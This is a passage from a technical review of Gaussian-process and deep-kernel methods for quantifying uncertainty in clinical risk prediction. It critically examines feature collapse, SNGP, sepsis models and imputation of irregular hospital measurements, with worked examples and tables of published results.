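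The penalty helps prevent overfitting when the kernel has only a few length-scales. A deep kernel has thousands of weights that all affect K, so the network can reduce the penalty by changing which patients count as similar.

### How the variance fails

An example with two patients shows the problem. Assume there is no noise and both patients have a prior variance of 1. The determinant in the penalty is then 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between their latent values. Suppose the network moves their feature vectors closer together, raising ρ from 0.14 to 0.99. If both patients have the outcome +1, the log marginal likelihood rises by 2.3, mostly because the penalty shrinks. If one has +1 and the other −1, it falls by 97. Training therefore pushes patients with the same outcome together and keeps patients with different outcomes apart.

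van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call the result feature collapse. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane. With no constraint, it squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

Something similar could happen to a patient with a rare poisoning. Suppose the network has learned to predict death from lactate and blood pressure and to ignore potassium, which is rarely extreme in the training data. A poisoned patient with normal lactate, normal blood pressure and very abnormal potassium then gets almost the same feature vector as hundreds of stable patients. With a prior variance of 3, the latent variance is 3.00 for a patient three length-scales from a point where the latent value is known exactly,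 but 0.03 for a patient a tenth of a length-scale away. The GP calculates both variances correctly, but the distance between feature vectors no longer reflects how unusual the patient is.

Checking calibration on ordinary test patients will not reveal this, because few of them are unusual. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make the same point about the test likelihood, a common measure for evaluating models with uncertainty estimates.

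Deep kernel learning also leaves out uncertainty that arises before the GP. One patient may have 44 heart rate readings and another only three, with copied values filling the gaps. The network produces one feature vector for each patient, and the GP treats both vectors as exact. Flags for copied values may change a vector, but they do not attach any uncertainty to it. The GP also does not account for uncertainty about the network's weights. Retraining the network from a different random start would produce different features and often a somewhat different risk for the same patient.

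### Preserving distances

One remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂, every pair of records should satisfy

$$L_1\,|x-x'| \;\le\; |g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; L_2\,|x-x'|$$

The lower limit rules out collapse. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the record from moving the patient a long way.

The usual way to approach this condition is to use residual layers with spectral normalisation. A residual layer computes r(x) from its input x and outputs x + r(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights so that r can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor c. The distance between two outputs then lies between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs. With c = 0.5 and four such layers, the final distance is between 0.06 and 5.1 times the original.

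The guarantee requires c to be below 1. Van Amersfoort's group set it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the lower limit no longer follows from the argument. They acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates have no guarantee and that layers that shrink the data violate the condition. Such layers are hard to avoid with hospital records. No continuous function can reduce a table of 48 by 76 numbers to a few dozen numbers without mapping some different tables to the same result.

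The constraint still seemed to help in practice. Models were trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested on whether their uncertainty was higher for pictures of house numbers. One deep kernel model without the constraint reached an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly. With the constraint it reached 0.959. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. But the constrained versions also used a newer network design. An ordinary network of that design, with no GP and no constraint, reached 0.932, so the constraint probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

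The best-known model of this type is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces the network's last layer with an approximate GP made from a fixed number of random cosine functions of the features. This is fast, but van Amersfoort's group found that SNGP's error bars in a region without data were wide after training on 1,000 points and narrow after training on a million, even though the region still had no data. Approximations that use inducing points do not have this problem. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network, but notes that it does not capture the differences between separate solutions that fit the data equally well.

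These variances are hard to check on real data because the true uncertainty is unknown. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and simulated the outcomes from known distributions, so they could calculate how uncertain a model should be at each point. The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for unconstrained deep kernel learning. The two methods also differ in their GP layers, so the researchers tested spectral normalisation separately by adding it to other methods. It raised the correlation by about 0.10 for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network. Stronger ordinary regularisation gave at most half that gain.

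The same study found a limit to detecting unusual cases by their distance from the training data. Models were trained on white wines, and their uncertainty was used to identify red wines. On all the wines, SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976, but a simple measure of distance from the training data did slightly better, at 0.982. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP fell to 0.547 and deep kernel learning to 0.469, while a classifier trained to tell the two apart still reached 0.954. The red wines had unusual combinations of ordinary values, as many unusual patients probably do.

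### Distributions on the earlier layers

Another remedy addresses uncertainty about the network's weights and leaves distances unchanged. Each weight gets a probability distribution instead of a single value. For each prediction, the software repeatedly draws a set of weights, computes the feature vector and passes it to the GP. The latent variance is the average of the GP's variances plus the variance of its means. If three draws give means of −2, −1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.25, the latent variance is 0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92.

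Li, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, tested this combination at Oxford. They used records from general practices across the UK, linked to hospital records, rather than intensive care data, to predict a first diagnosis within six months. The cohorts contained 788,880 patients for heart failure (8.3% with the diagnosis), 913,799 for diabetes (11.3%) and 1,453,012 for depression (16%). All the patients had at least three years of records and ten different diagnosis codes, so the study provides little evidence about people with sparse records.

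A transformer reads each patient's diagnoses, medicines and ages. The researchers compared six versions of the model. Two had a GP on top of an ordinary network, with different arrangements of 40 inducing points. Three had no GP and placed distributions on the embedding layer (which gives each medical code its own list of numbers), the output layer, or both. The sixth, a combined model, had distributions on the embeddings and a GP as the output.

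All six ranked patients about equally well. For heart failure, the combined model's AUROC was 0.941, and both ordinary GP versions reached 0.945. Average precision (the share of flagged patients who do get the diagnosis, averaged over cut-offs) was 0.625 for the combined model and 0.645 and 0.649 for the ordinary GP versions. Adding distributions to the embeddings therefore reduced accuracy slightly.

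The main evidence of overconfidence was in the rare class, the patients who get the diagnosis. The researchers drew 30 sets of weights and plotted a calibration curve for each. For heart failure, the models without a GP gave nearly the same curve every time at high predicted risks, although their average precision was only 0.63 to 0.65. The combined model's curves varied widely at high risks for all three diseases, which the researchers attribute to too few positive cases. The combined model was also more accurate among its most confident predictions. For depression, it generally avoided probabilities above 80% or below 10%.

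This kind of caution is a drawback when the outcome is rare. The researchers acknowledge that the combined model overestimated the risk of all three diseases. This may be partly because its GP had a prior mean of zero, which pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%.

They also compared the uncertainty of wrong and right predictions. In the ordinary GP versions, wrong predictions had about the same uncertainty as right ones, or even less. Feature collapse would produce this pattern, because a misclassified patient would be placed among patients with the opposite outcome and get a small variance. The study did not test for collapse, but the design of the GP versions favoured it. They compressed each record to 24 numbers, compared with 150 for the others, and nothing constrained the distances. Van Amersfoort's group had warned that compressing to 25 numbers, as an earlier model did, increases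 the risk of collapse.

For the models whose wrong predictions were more uncertain than their correct ones, the researchers measured the gap with a divergence between the two distributions of uncertainty. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same, and higher values are better.

| Distributions on | Heart failure, positive | Heart failure, negative | Diabetes, positive | Diabetes, negative | Depression, positive | Depression, negative |
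|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, with a GP output | 0.330 | 0.867 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.279 |
| Embeddings only | 0.298 | 0.995 | 0.585 | 0.286 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 0.360 | 0.224 | 0.427 | 0.311 | 0.009 | 0.158 |

The combined model is clearly ahead in only one of the six columns, negative predictions for depression. According to the paper's abstract, the combined model identifies misclassifications better than both GPs and Bayesian networks, but the results support this only for GPs.

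The test also favours any model that is uncertain near 50%. The researchers measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability. With a logistic link, a latent standard deviation of 0.5 becomes about 0.12 at a risk of 50% and 0.02 at 5%. Wrong predictions tend to lie near 50%, so they would have a larger standard deviation even if the latent uncertainty were the same for every patient.

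*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies neural networks with distributions on their weights, and no GP, to intensive care data. The researchers trained small networks on 40,406 MIMIC-III records and tested whether they could detect 5,357 newborns as unfamiliar patients. Their method was the best at detecting the newborns, but an ensemble of ordinary networks predicted adult deaths better, with an AUROC of 0.929 and a lower average penalty for confident errors (0.300 against 0.433). Newborns are an easy test because their age alone identifies them.

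### UNITE

*UNITE* (2021) is a deep kernel model for insurance claims, which again are not intensive care data. Chen, Liang and colleagues used it to detect nonalcoholic steatohepatitis, a fatty liver disease (9,640 patients with the disease and 41,777 without), and Alzheimer's disease (29,031 with and 43,424 without). A transformer processes the diagnosis and medication codes, and smaller networks process age, sex, location and 34 public health statistics for the patient's area, such as smoking and obesity rates. The model combines the networks' outputs into 16 numbers per patient and applies a GP with 200 inducing points. The researchers first trained the network with an ordinary classifier, then trained the network and the GP together.

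For the liver disease, the GP model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.609, compared with 0.569 for the best competing model. Replacing the GP with an ordinary output layer lowered the area to 0.517. Replacing it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results, gave 0.608. For Alzheimer's disease, the dropout version scored slightly higher than the GP version, at 0.869 against 0.856. Averaging over uncertainty may therefore have helped, but this did not require a GP.

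To test the uncertainty, the researchers withheld the patients with the highest uncertainty scores and measured performance on the rest.

| Liver disease patients withheld | F1 score | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 ± 0.007 | 0.609 ± 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.592 ± 0.028 | 0.587 ± 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.608 ± 0.059 | 0.602 ± 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.621 ± 0.080 | 0.610 ± 0.012 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. The score rose steadily, but its gain of 0.049 after withholding 80% of patients was smaller than the variation of 0.080 between three runs. The area under the precision-recall curve did not improve. For Alzheimer's disease, withholding 20% of patients raised this area from 0.856 to 0.890.

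Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about the GP. The paper defines the uncertainty score as the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a predicted risk p. The two patients at 25% described earlier, one with no latent variance and one with a lot, would both score 0.19. If the software follows the formula, withholding the most uncertain patients means withholding those closest to 50%, which any risk model can do.

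The researchers also show that the kernel sorts 200 unseen patients into two groups that match their diagnoses, and they suggest using the kernel to find similar patients for a doctor to review. A collapsed network would produce the same two groups, because it makes all patients with the same diagnosis look alike.

### Distance preservation in hospital records

Very few studies have applied distance-preserving GP layers to hospital time series. Most medical uses of SNGP are on images, such as microscope pictures of blood cells in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) and tumour slides in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*.

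A closer example, which uses a table of patient features, shows that models can predict risk equally well but have very different uncertainty estimates. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict death from prostate cancer within 13 years, using data from 7,664 men, of whom 536 died of it. SNGP, an ensemble of 500 networks and a network with distributions on its weights all had an AUROC of about 0.86 and equally good calibration. When the men were sorted by epistemic uncertainty, SNGP's predictions became worse as its uncertainty rose, as they should, but the other two methods' predictions became better.

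The main study on intensive care time series is *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025), from the same Leipzig group. They trained transformers on the MIMIC-III mortality task and compared four averaged SNGP models with an ensemble of eight ordinary transformers. The AUROC was 0.855 for SNGP and 0.858 for the ensemble.

The researchers then created artificial patients by replacing some entries in real records. They flagged patients whose uncertainty was above a threshold, which they set so that it also flagged 30% of ordinary test patients. When the replacements were random numbers, SNGP missed 0.6% of the altered patients and the ensemble 1.6%. When they were real entries from other patients, SNGP missed 22.3% and the ensemble 33.7%. As with the wines, unusual combinations of ordinary values were much harder to detect than unusual values.

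The network only partly preserved distances. The researchers could constrain the ordinary layers to preserve them, but there was no established way to do this for the attention mechanism, which relates the entries to one another. The model also averages all the entries to get the feature vector, and two very different stays can have the same average. The researchers list both as possible reasons for the missed patients, and caution that their artificial patients may not resemble any that a hospital would admit. They did not report whether SNGP's uncertainty was higher for the real patients whose deaths it failed to predict.

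## Handling irregular measurements with a Gaussian process over time

Deep kernel models usually start from a table in which software has filled the gaps with old values. A GP over time makes this unnecessary. It estimates each vital sign and laboratory value at every hour of the stay, with a standard deviation that grows as the last reading gets older, and a classifier can use both the estimate and its standard deviation. In the best-known study of this design, on sepsis at Duke University, the GP clearly improved the predictions, but it is less clear how much the standard deviations contributed. The design also depends on the doubtful assumption that the times of the readings contain no information about the patient.

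### Filling a gap with a curve

Suppose a vital sign is on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Let its true values at times t and t′, in hours, have the covariance

$$k(t,t') = \exp\left(-\frac{|t-t'|}{6}\right)$$

This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel. Its curves are continuous but jagged, which suits noisy physiological data better than the very smooth curves of the squared exponential. If the noise variance is 0.1 and the patient has a single reading y, the regression formulas give, h hours later,

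$$\text{mean} = \frac{y\,e^{-h/6}}{1.1}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1-\frac{e^{-h/3}}{1.1}$$

For a reading two standard deviations above average, the results are as follows.

| Hours since the reading | GP estimate | Standard deviation | Value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 2 |

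When the reading is taken, the estimate is already a little below 2 because some of the excess is probably noise. After six hours, it has fallen two thirds of the way back to average, and the standard deviation is almost as large as if there had been no reading. If the kernel is right, the GP's typical error at that point is 0.94, compared with 1.63 for the carried-forward value.

A second reading of 2 at twelve hours would raise the estimate for hour six to 1.19, with a standard deviation of 0.88. The later reading is useful for reconstructing the past, but a live alert at hour six cannot use it.

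All these numbers depend on the six-hour length-scale. If it were 24 hours, the estimate six hours after the single reading would be 1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.67.

### Several variables at once

In the usual multitask GP, the covariance between variable m at time t and variable m′ at time t′ is a product:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f_m(t),f_{m'}(t')\big) = K^M_{mm'}\;k^t(t,t')$$

K^M is a table of covariances between the variables, and k^t gives the correlation over time. Suppose the reading in the example is a heart rate, nobody has measured the patient's lactate, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance between the heart rate reading and the lactate value one hour later is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. The estimated lactate is then 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.87. With a separate GP for each variable, the estimate would be 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

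The correlations help only because records are noisy and incomplete. If staff measured every variable at the same times and without error, K^M would cancel out of the formula for the mean, and each estimate would depend only on that variable's own readings. Laboratory values that staff measure once or twice a day benefit most.

Ghassemi, Pimentel and colleagues, in *A Multivariate Timeseries Modeling Approach to Severity of Illness Assessment and Forecasting*, compared multitask and separate GPs on 35 patients with brain injuries. They created artificial gaps in ten-minute stretches of skull pressure and arterial blood pressure, recorded every ten seconds. The multitask GP reduced the typical error from 0.91 to 0.69 for skull pressure and from 2.77 to 1.98 for blood pressure. These signals are recorded frequently and closely linked, so the result may not carry over to blood tests taken hours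 apart.

The improvement requires more computation. For M variables with n readings each, the main computation for a joint GP grows with M³n³, compared with Mn³ for separate GPs. With 34 variables, that is 1,156 times as much work, although in practice the covariance matrix only needs to cover the readings that exist.

The product form also gives every variable the same length-scale, even though heart rate can change within minutes and albumin, a blood protein, takes days to change. Later models, such as the sepsis model *MGP-AttTCN*, instead add up several products, each with its own length-scale.

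*Sparse Multi-Output Gaussian Processes for Medical Time Series Prediction* (2017) describes a more flexible kernel for 24 variables, 20 of them laboratory values. The kernel has many parameters, so the model uses priors that favour setting most of them to zero. The model also adapts to each new patient as readings arrive. If all patients shared one kernel, a patient whose blood pressure swings widely would get the same error bars as a stable patient measured at the same times.

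### Feeding the curves to a classifier

Li and Marlin (2016), in *A scalable end-to-end Gaussian process adapter for irregularly sampled time series classification*, worked out how to connect such a GP to almost any classifier. Their GP adapter converts each patient's readings into a normal distribution over the values at a fixed set of times, for instance every hour, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The software then draws several complete records z from that distribution, runs the classifier on each and averages the losses. Training looks for the classifier weights w and GP parameters θ that minimise the expected loss over all N patients:

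$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\Sigma_i)}\big[\ell(f(z_i;w),\,y_i)\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, y_i is the patient's outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. To make training possible, the software computes each draw as z = μ + Σ^{1/2}ξ, where ξ is a list of standard normal random numbers. Because ξ does not depend on θ, the error signal can pass back through the draw and adjust the GP. Computing Σ^{1/2} exactly would be slow for long records, so Li and Marlin used the Lanczos method, an approximation that only needs products of Σ with vectors.

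Uncertainty about a patient's lactate can change the predicted risk of sepsis. Suppose this risk is Φ(z − 2), where z is the patient's current lactate. One patient has just had a lactate reading of exactly 0, and another has not been tested. Both have an estimated lactate of 0, so a classifier that receives only this estimate gives both a risk of 2.3%. Averaging the risk over draws of z instead gives 2.8% for the tested patient and 7.9% for the untested one, whose lactate might well be high.

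Averaging the sampled risks gives a single number, so a hospital could also look at their spread to see how much a prediction depends on missing readings. The spread would not show whether the training data included similar patients, because the adapter does not change the classifier.

Li and Marlin tested the adapter on 4,478 recordings of eight types of hand gesture. They kept a random tenth of each recording's 945 points and trained three classifiers in four ways. The table gives the percentage of the 896 test gestures that each classified correctly.

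| GP parameters chosen by | Classifier trained on | Logistic regression | Feedforward network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the readings | Mean only | 77.90 | 85.49 | 87.61 |
| Fit to the readings | Draws | 78.23 | 87.05 | 88.17 |
| Classification loss | Mean only | 79.12 | 86.49 | 89.84 |
| Classification loss | Draws | 79.24 | 87.95 | 91.41 |

Training on draws was better in all six comparisons, but the largest gain for the end-to-end version, 1.57 points, amounts to 14 gestures. All the predictions used the mean alone, so the draws helped only during training. They may have worked partly as data augmentation, since a network trained on many slightly different versions of each record is less likely to memorise it. Gaps made by removing a random tenth of the points are also easier to handle than the gaps in hospital records.

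Fitting the GP to the classification loss improved accuracy, but it removes the reason to trust the error bars, because the kernel that best predicts the label may not be the one that best describes the readings. The expected loss also penalises disagreement between draws from the GP. If a patient has sepsis and two draws give risks of 90% and 10%, the average penalty is 1.20 with the usual logarithmic loss, compared with 0.69 if both gave 50%. Training can reduce that penalty by making the classifier less sensitive to uncertain values, which is sensible, or by shrinking the GP's variance, which may not be justified. Only comparing the GP's predictions with withheld readings would show which had happened.

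### The Duke sepsis model

*Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (Futoma, Hariharan and Heller, 2017) combined the adapter with a multitask GP and a recurrent network. The data covered 49,312 admissions to the Duke University hospitals over 18 months. They included every kind of inpatient, not only those in intensive care, and 21.4% had sepsis by the study's definition. The average stay was 122 hours.

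The GP modelled 34 variables (5 vital signs and 29 laboratory values). Nearly all patients had at least one reading of each vital sign, but only 2% to 4% had certain rare tests, such as ammonia. The GP used the kernel from the worked example, with a single length-scale learned in training, and shared its parameters across all patients. For each patient, the software drew ten complete hourly records. For each hour, the network received the 34 drawn values, counts of the drugs given from eight classes, and 35 facts known at admission, such as age and earlier illnesses. The risk score was the average of the network's outputs. One pass through the training data took about ten hours, and one prediction took 0.3 seconds.

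The researchers trained on 80% of the admissions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%, about 4,900 admissions. Four hours before the onset of sepsis, at a cut-off that caught 85% of cases, the precision was 0.64, or roughly one false alarm for every two true ones. At the same sensitivity, the hospital's existing tool, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), produced about 2.5 false alarms for every true one, and nurses had been cancelling 63.4% of its alerts.

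The fairer comparison is with a recurrent network of the same size that received hourly averages, with the last value carried forward to fill gaps. The GP model improved the AUROC by 4.3% and the area under the precision-recall curve by 11.1% over that network. Its gains over NEWS were 19.4% and 55.5%.

The precision is probably higher than staff would see in practice. It depends heavily on how common sepsis is. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only about one alarm in four would be correct in a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis.

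The researchers scored patients with sepsis a given number of hours before its onset, and the other patients the same number of hours before discharge. Most patients about to go home are well, so they are easier to tell apart from patients about to develop sepsis than ordinary ward patients would be. The Duke group, which planned to show the scores to a hospital response team, later designed a validation scheme to imitate live use.

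### What the uncertainty added

The 4.3% gain in AUROC between the two networks cannot be attributed to the GP's uncertainty alone, because the GP also smooths noisy readings, moves its estimates back toward the average as the last reading gets older, uses readings of one variable to estimate others, and has parameters trained for the prediction task.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, Futoma and colleagues built a version of their model that received only the GP's posterior mean in both training and testing, with everything else unchanged. They also trained two versions with a separate GP for each variable, one with a shared length-scale and one with a length-scale for each.

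The full model generally did best, but the researchers describe its advantage over the mean-only version as modest and show it only as curves in a figure. The two had about the same precision within a few hours of sepsis, and the gap was largest between about three and seven hours before onset. All four GP versions did considerably better than the models without a GP, especially in the last four hours.

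This pattern suggests that most of the benefit came from better estimates of the missing values. Uncertainty may matter more several hours ahead, when few tests have come back. But the study reports no confidence intervals for the difference, and a small gain on about 1,050 patients with sepsis could also come from the draws acting as data augmentation, as they may have with the gestures. Training on draws and predicting from the mean would help separate the two explanations.

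The mean also contains some information about uncertainty, because it decays towards the average after a measurement. A value of 0.67 may follow a high reading from six hours ago, and the network can learn to discount such values. But it cannot tell an old high reading from a recent, slightly raised one if both give the same estimate.

### Kernel settings as features

The settings of a fitted GP also summarise patterns in a patient's record, such as how quickly it changes and which variables move together. Ghassemi and colleagues fitted a separate multitask GP to each patient and used its settings as features for an ordinary classifier.

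Their data were clinical notes for 10,202 patients from an earlier version of MIMIC. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, represented each note as proportions of 50 topics. The researchers kept the nine topics most strongly associated with death or survival and fitted a multitask GP to how their proportions changed over the stay. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death in hospital from different combinations of features, measured on 3,040 held-out patients. SAPS-I, an early version of the SAPS severity score, covers the first 24 hours.

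| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAPS-I | 0.702 |
| GP settings | 0.749 |
| Average topic proportions | 0.759 |
| SAPS-I and GP settings | 0.775 |
| Average topic proportions and GP settings | 0.788 |
| All three | 0.812 |

Adding SAPS-I raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.812. The paper's abstract attributes this gain to the GP settings, but both models include them. Adding the settings to the topic proportions raised the AUROC by 0.029. The table has no model with only SAPS-I and topic proportions, so the settings' contribution to the best model is unknown.

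The study did not test early warning, since it used notes up to the patient's first discharge from intensive care, and one of the nine topics concerned discussions of end-of-life care. Some patients had only six notes, which give 54 topic proportions to estimate the 45 distinct entries of a full covariance matrix for nine topics. The method uses only the best-fitting GP settings, so it discards the uncertainty about them.

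### Comparing ways to fill the gaps

Newer studies compare GPs with other methods of imputation (replacing missing values with estimates). Researchers usually hide some recorded readings, estimate them and measure the error.

*Integrative Analysis and Imputation of Multiple Data Streams via Deep Gaussian Processes* (Septiandri, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested a deep GP, in which the outputs of some GPs are the inputs of another. Time was the input, blood pH was the final output, and three quantities that determine pH (carbon dioxide, lactate and the balance of certain salts) made up the middle layer. The data came from 14 admissions to a children's intensive care unit, each with 19 to 115 hourly readings, and the researchers hid 10% to 40% of the values at random.

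For the three intermediate quantities, the deep GP had the lowest error when 10% or 20% of values were missing. A set of simpler GPs matched it at 30% and was slightly better at 40%. For pH, an ordinary GP on the pH readings was best throughout, and carrying the last value forward did about as well when few values were missing. The abstract's ranking of the deep GP above individually fitted GPs therefore reflects only part of the results. The deep GP's standard deviation for lactate was smaller when the other quantities were available, as it should be, but the researchers showed this in one example and did not check how often the true values fell within the error bars.

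Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025), in *Impute With Confidence*, studied uncertainty in imputation using records from 175,763 patients in three intensive care databases. They used two neural networks with dropout, which earlier work had shown to approximate a deep GP, rather than fitting a GP itself. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across 16 random runs. For six vital signs, the error rose steadily with this uncertainty in all three databases, for both networks and for five ways of hiding values.

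The researchers then filled in only the values with the lowest uncertainty, left the rest missing and trained a boosting model to predict death. In one case, on a database of many American hospitals, predictions were best with the most certain 60% of missing values filled in. In another, on a Swiss database, the best share was 20%. Many other combinations had no clear optimum. The researchers tried eleven thresholds for each and measured performance on validation data, so some apparent optima would arise by chance. The study gives good evidence that uncertainty can identify poor estimates of vital signs, but weak evidence that using it improves predictions of death.

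The choice of imputation method can matter even when overall performance barely changes. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods, none of them a GP, on 40,336 intensive care patients, using the same boosting model with each. Carrying values forward gave the highest AUROC for hourly predictions, at 0.787. Filling gaps with the average gave 0.733, and the more elaborate methods gave between 0.722 and 0.732.

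The researchers then flagged the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk under each method. A list of ten patients flagged by carrying values forward would differ from any other method's list by roughly four patients. Among the other eight methods, 22 of 28 pairs had no statistically significant difference in patient-level AUROC, yet the patients flagged by both methods made up only 52% to 75% of those flagged by either. Most patients flagged by only one method did not have sepsis, so changing the method mainly replaced some false alarms with others.

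Replacing carried-forward values with a GP would presumably also change which patients trigger an alarm. The Duke results show that average performance improved, but they don't identify the patients who gained or lost an alarm.

### When a measurement is itself a warning sign

All the tests that hide readings at random leave out the hardest problem, which is that staff choose when to measure and measure the patients they are worried about. In the data that Siddappa and colleagues used, 25 of the 26 laboratory variables were missing in more than 90% of patient-hours. They cite an earlier study of MIMIC-III in which a record of which values were missing, without any of the measured values, predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68.

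A GP's formulas treat measurement times as fixed in advance. This does not bias the estimates if staff decide when to measure using only readings that are also in the model. For example, if a nurse orders a lactate test because the recorded blood pressure is falling, a multitask GP with the right kernel already accounts for the fall. The estimates become biased when staff react to something the model does not include, such as grey skin or new confusion.

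The direction of the bias is easiest to see for patients with no readings. Suppose the true lactate values of all patients follow a standard normal distribution, and staff test half of the patients with a value above 1 but only a tenth of the rest. The average is 0.59 among tested patients and −0.12 among untested ones. Analysts usually centre and scale each variable using the recorded values, so the GP's prior mean for an untested patient is 0.59 instead of −0.12. Its standard deviation is also too large, at 1.11 instead of 0.93. The GP makes untested patients look sicker and their lactate values more uncertain than they are, because it does not account for staff testing patients with lower lactate less often.

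After an abnormal reading, the bias depends on why staff stopped measuring. Septiandri and colleagues note that clinicians may measure less often when a patient improves, in which case the estimate of 0.67 six hours after a reading of 2 would be too high. But staff may also not repeat a test because the patient is stably ill and the result would not change the treatment, in which case the estimate would be too low.

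Siddappa and colleagues suspect that the second problem explains why carrying values forward did so well in their study. Laboratory values tend to be abnormal when staff request them, and methods that fill gaps with typical values dilute that signal, as would a GP that returns to the average. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they offer another, that old extreme values accumulate during long stays. When only the carried-forward model flagged a patient with sepsis, the first alert came a median of five hours before onset, compared with 22 to 26 hours when both models did.

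One remedy is to tell the classifier which values were measured. In *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, a follow-up to the Duke model, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) gave the network a list of the laboratory tests done since the previous hour. They also gave the GP three length-scales instead of one, let drugs shift the expected course of each variable, and trained on the hours around the onset of sepsis. The new model did better than the old one, but the overall gain combines the effects of all four changes.

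The boosting results give a rough idea of how large the effect is. Boosting can handle missing values directly, so it can learn from the pattern of gaps. In the comparison by Siddappa and colleagues, boosting reached an hourly AUROC of 0.744 this way, compared with 0.733 when the gaps were filled with averages, which hid the pattern.

Another remedy is to give the classifier the GP's variance as an extra input. Moor, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Path Imputation Strategies for Signature Models of Irregular Time Series*, point out that with the standard adapter, each draw looks like a complete record, with no sign of which values are uncertain. They replaced the draws with the mean and variance at each time. On recordings of handwritten characters, this raised the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the characters) of a recurrent network from 97.7% to 98.2%, and that of a simpler model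 built on summary statistics of the curve's shape from 62.4% to 88.6%.

These gains may come from the timing of the readings rather than from uncertainty. A GP's variance depends on when the readings were taken, so it is a smoothed version of the pattern of gaps. In this test, the researchers had deleted between 40% and 60% of the points, at a rate that depended on the character, so the gaps helped to identify the character. In a hospital, too, a classifier that benefits from the variance may be learning that frequent testing is a bad sign.

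Learning from which tests staff order can improve a model's predictions while making them less useful, because the model may partly predict what staff already suspect. The Duke definition of sepsis, for example, required a blood culture, which staff take only when they suspect an infection. The follow-up paper describes a patient whose risk score rose to near certainty 17 hours before the first antibiotics, but this followed a high lactate result, so somebody had already ordered the test.

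The most direct remedy is to model the measurement times together with the values. For example, the rate at which staff measure a variable could be proportional to exp(b·f), where f is its true value and b is a positive number. If the current estimate of f is normally distributed, a new test order raises its mean by b times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. With b = 0.5, the estimate six hours after the reading of 2 would jump from 0.67 to 1.11 when staff ordered a new test, before any result. Every hour without an order would lower the estimate slightly.

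Choosing b is difficult because it describes how staff respond to values that nobody recorded, so the data cannot fully determine it. A poor choice would bias the estimates in a new way. Missingness indicators avoid that choice by letting the classifier learn directly how test orders relate to the outcome, but they leave the GP's own estimates and error bars uncorrected.

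## Computing the risk directly from the time-series model

The Duke sepsis model uses a GP to estimate missing values and a neural network to turn the estimates into a risk, but the risk can also be computed without a neural network. One GP can model the readings of patients who deteriorate and another the readings of those who do not. A new patient's risk is then calculated from how well each GP fits that patient's readings. Other models link the GP's curves to the rate at which the event occurs, or estimate missing values and classify the patient in a single fit.

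These models have outperformed others in published comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The main studies did not test calibration, a serious omission because errors in the GP's description of the signals can directly distort the predicted risk.

### One Gaussian process per outcome

Suppose a share π of patients deteriorate. Write y for a patient's readings so far, p₁(y) for their joint normal density under the GP fitted to patients who deteriorated, and p₀(y) for their density under the GP fitted to the others. Bayes' rule gives the risk:

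$$R = \frac{\pi\,p_1(y)}{\pi\,p_1(y)+(1-\pi)\,p_0(y)}$$

The odds of deterioration after the readings are the odds before them multiplied by the likelihood ratio p₁(y)/p₀(y). If 9% of patients deteriorate, the starting odds are 0.099. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.99, a risk of about 50%, and a ratio of 0.1 lowers the risk to about 1%.

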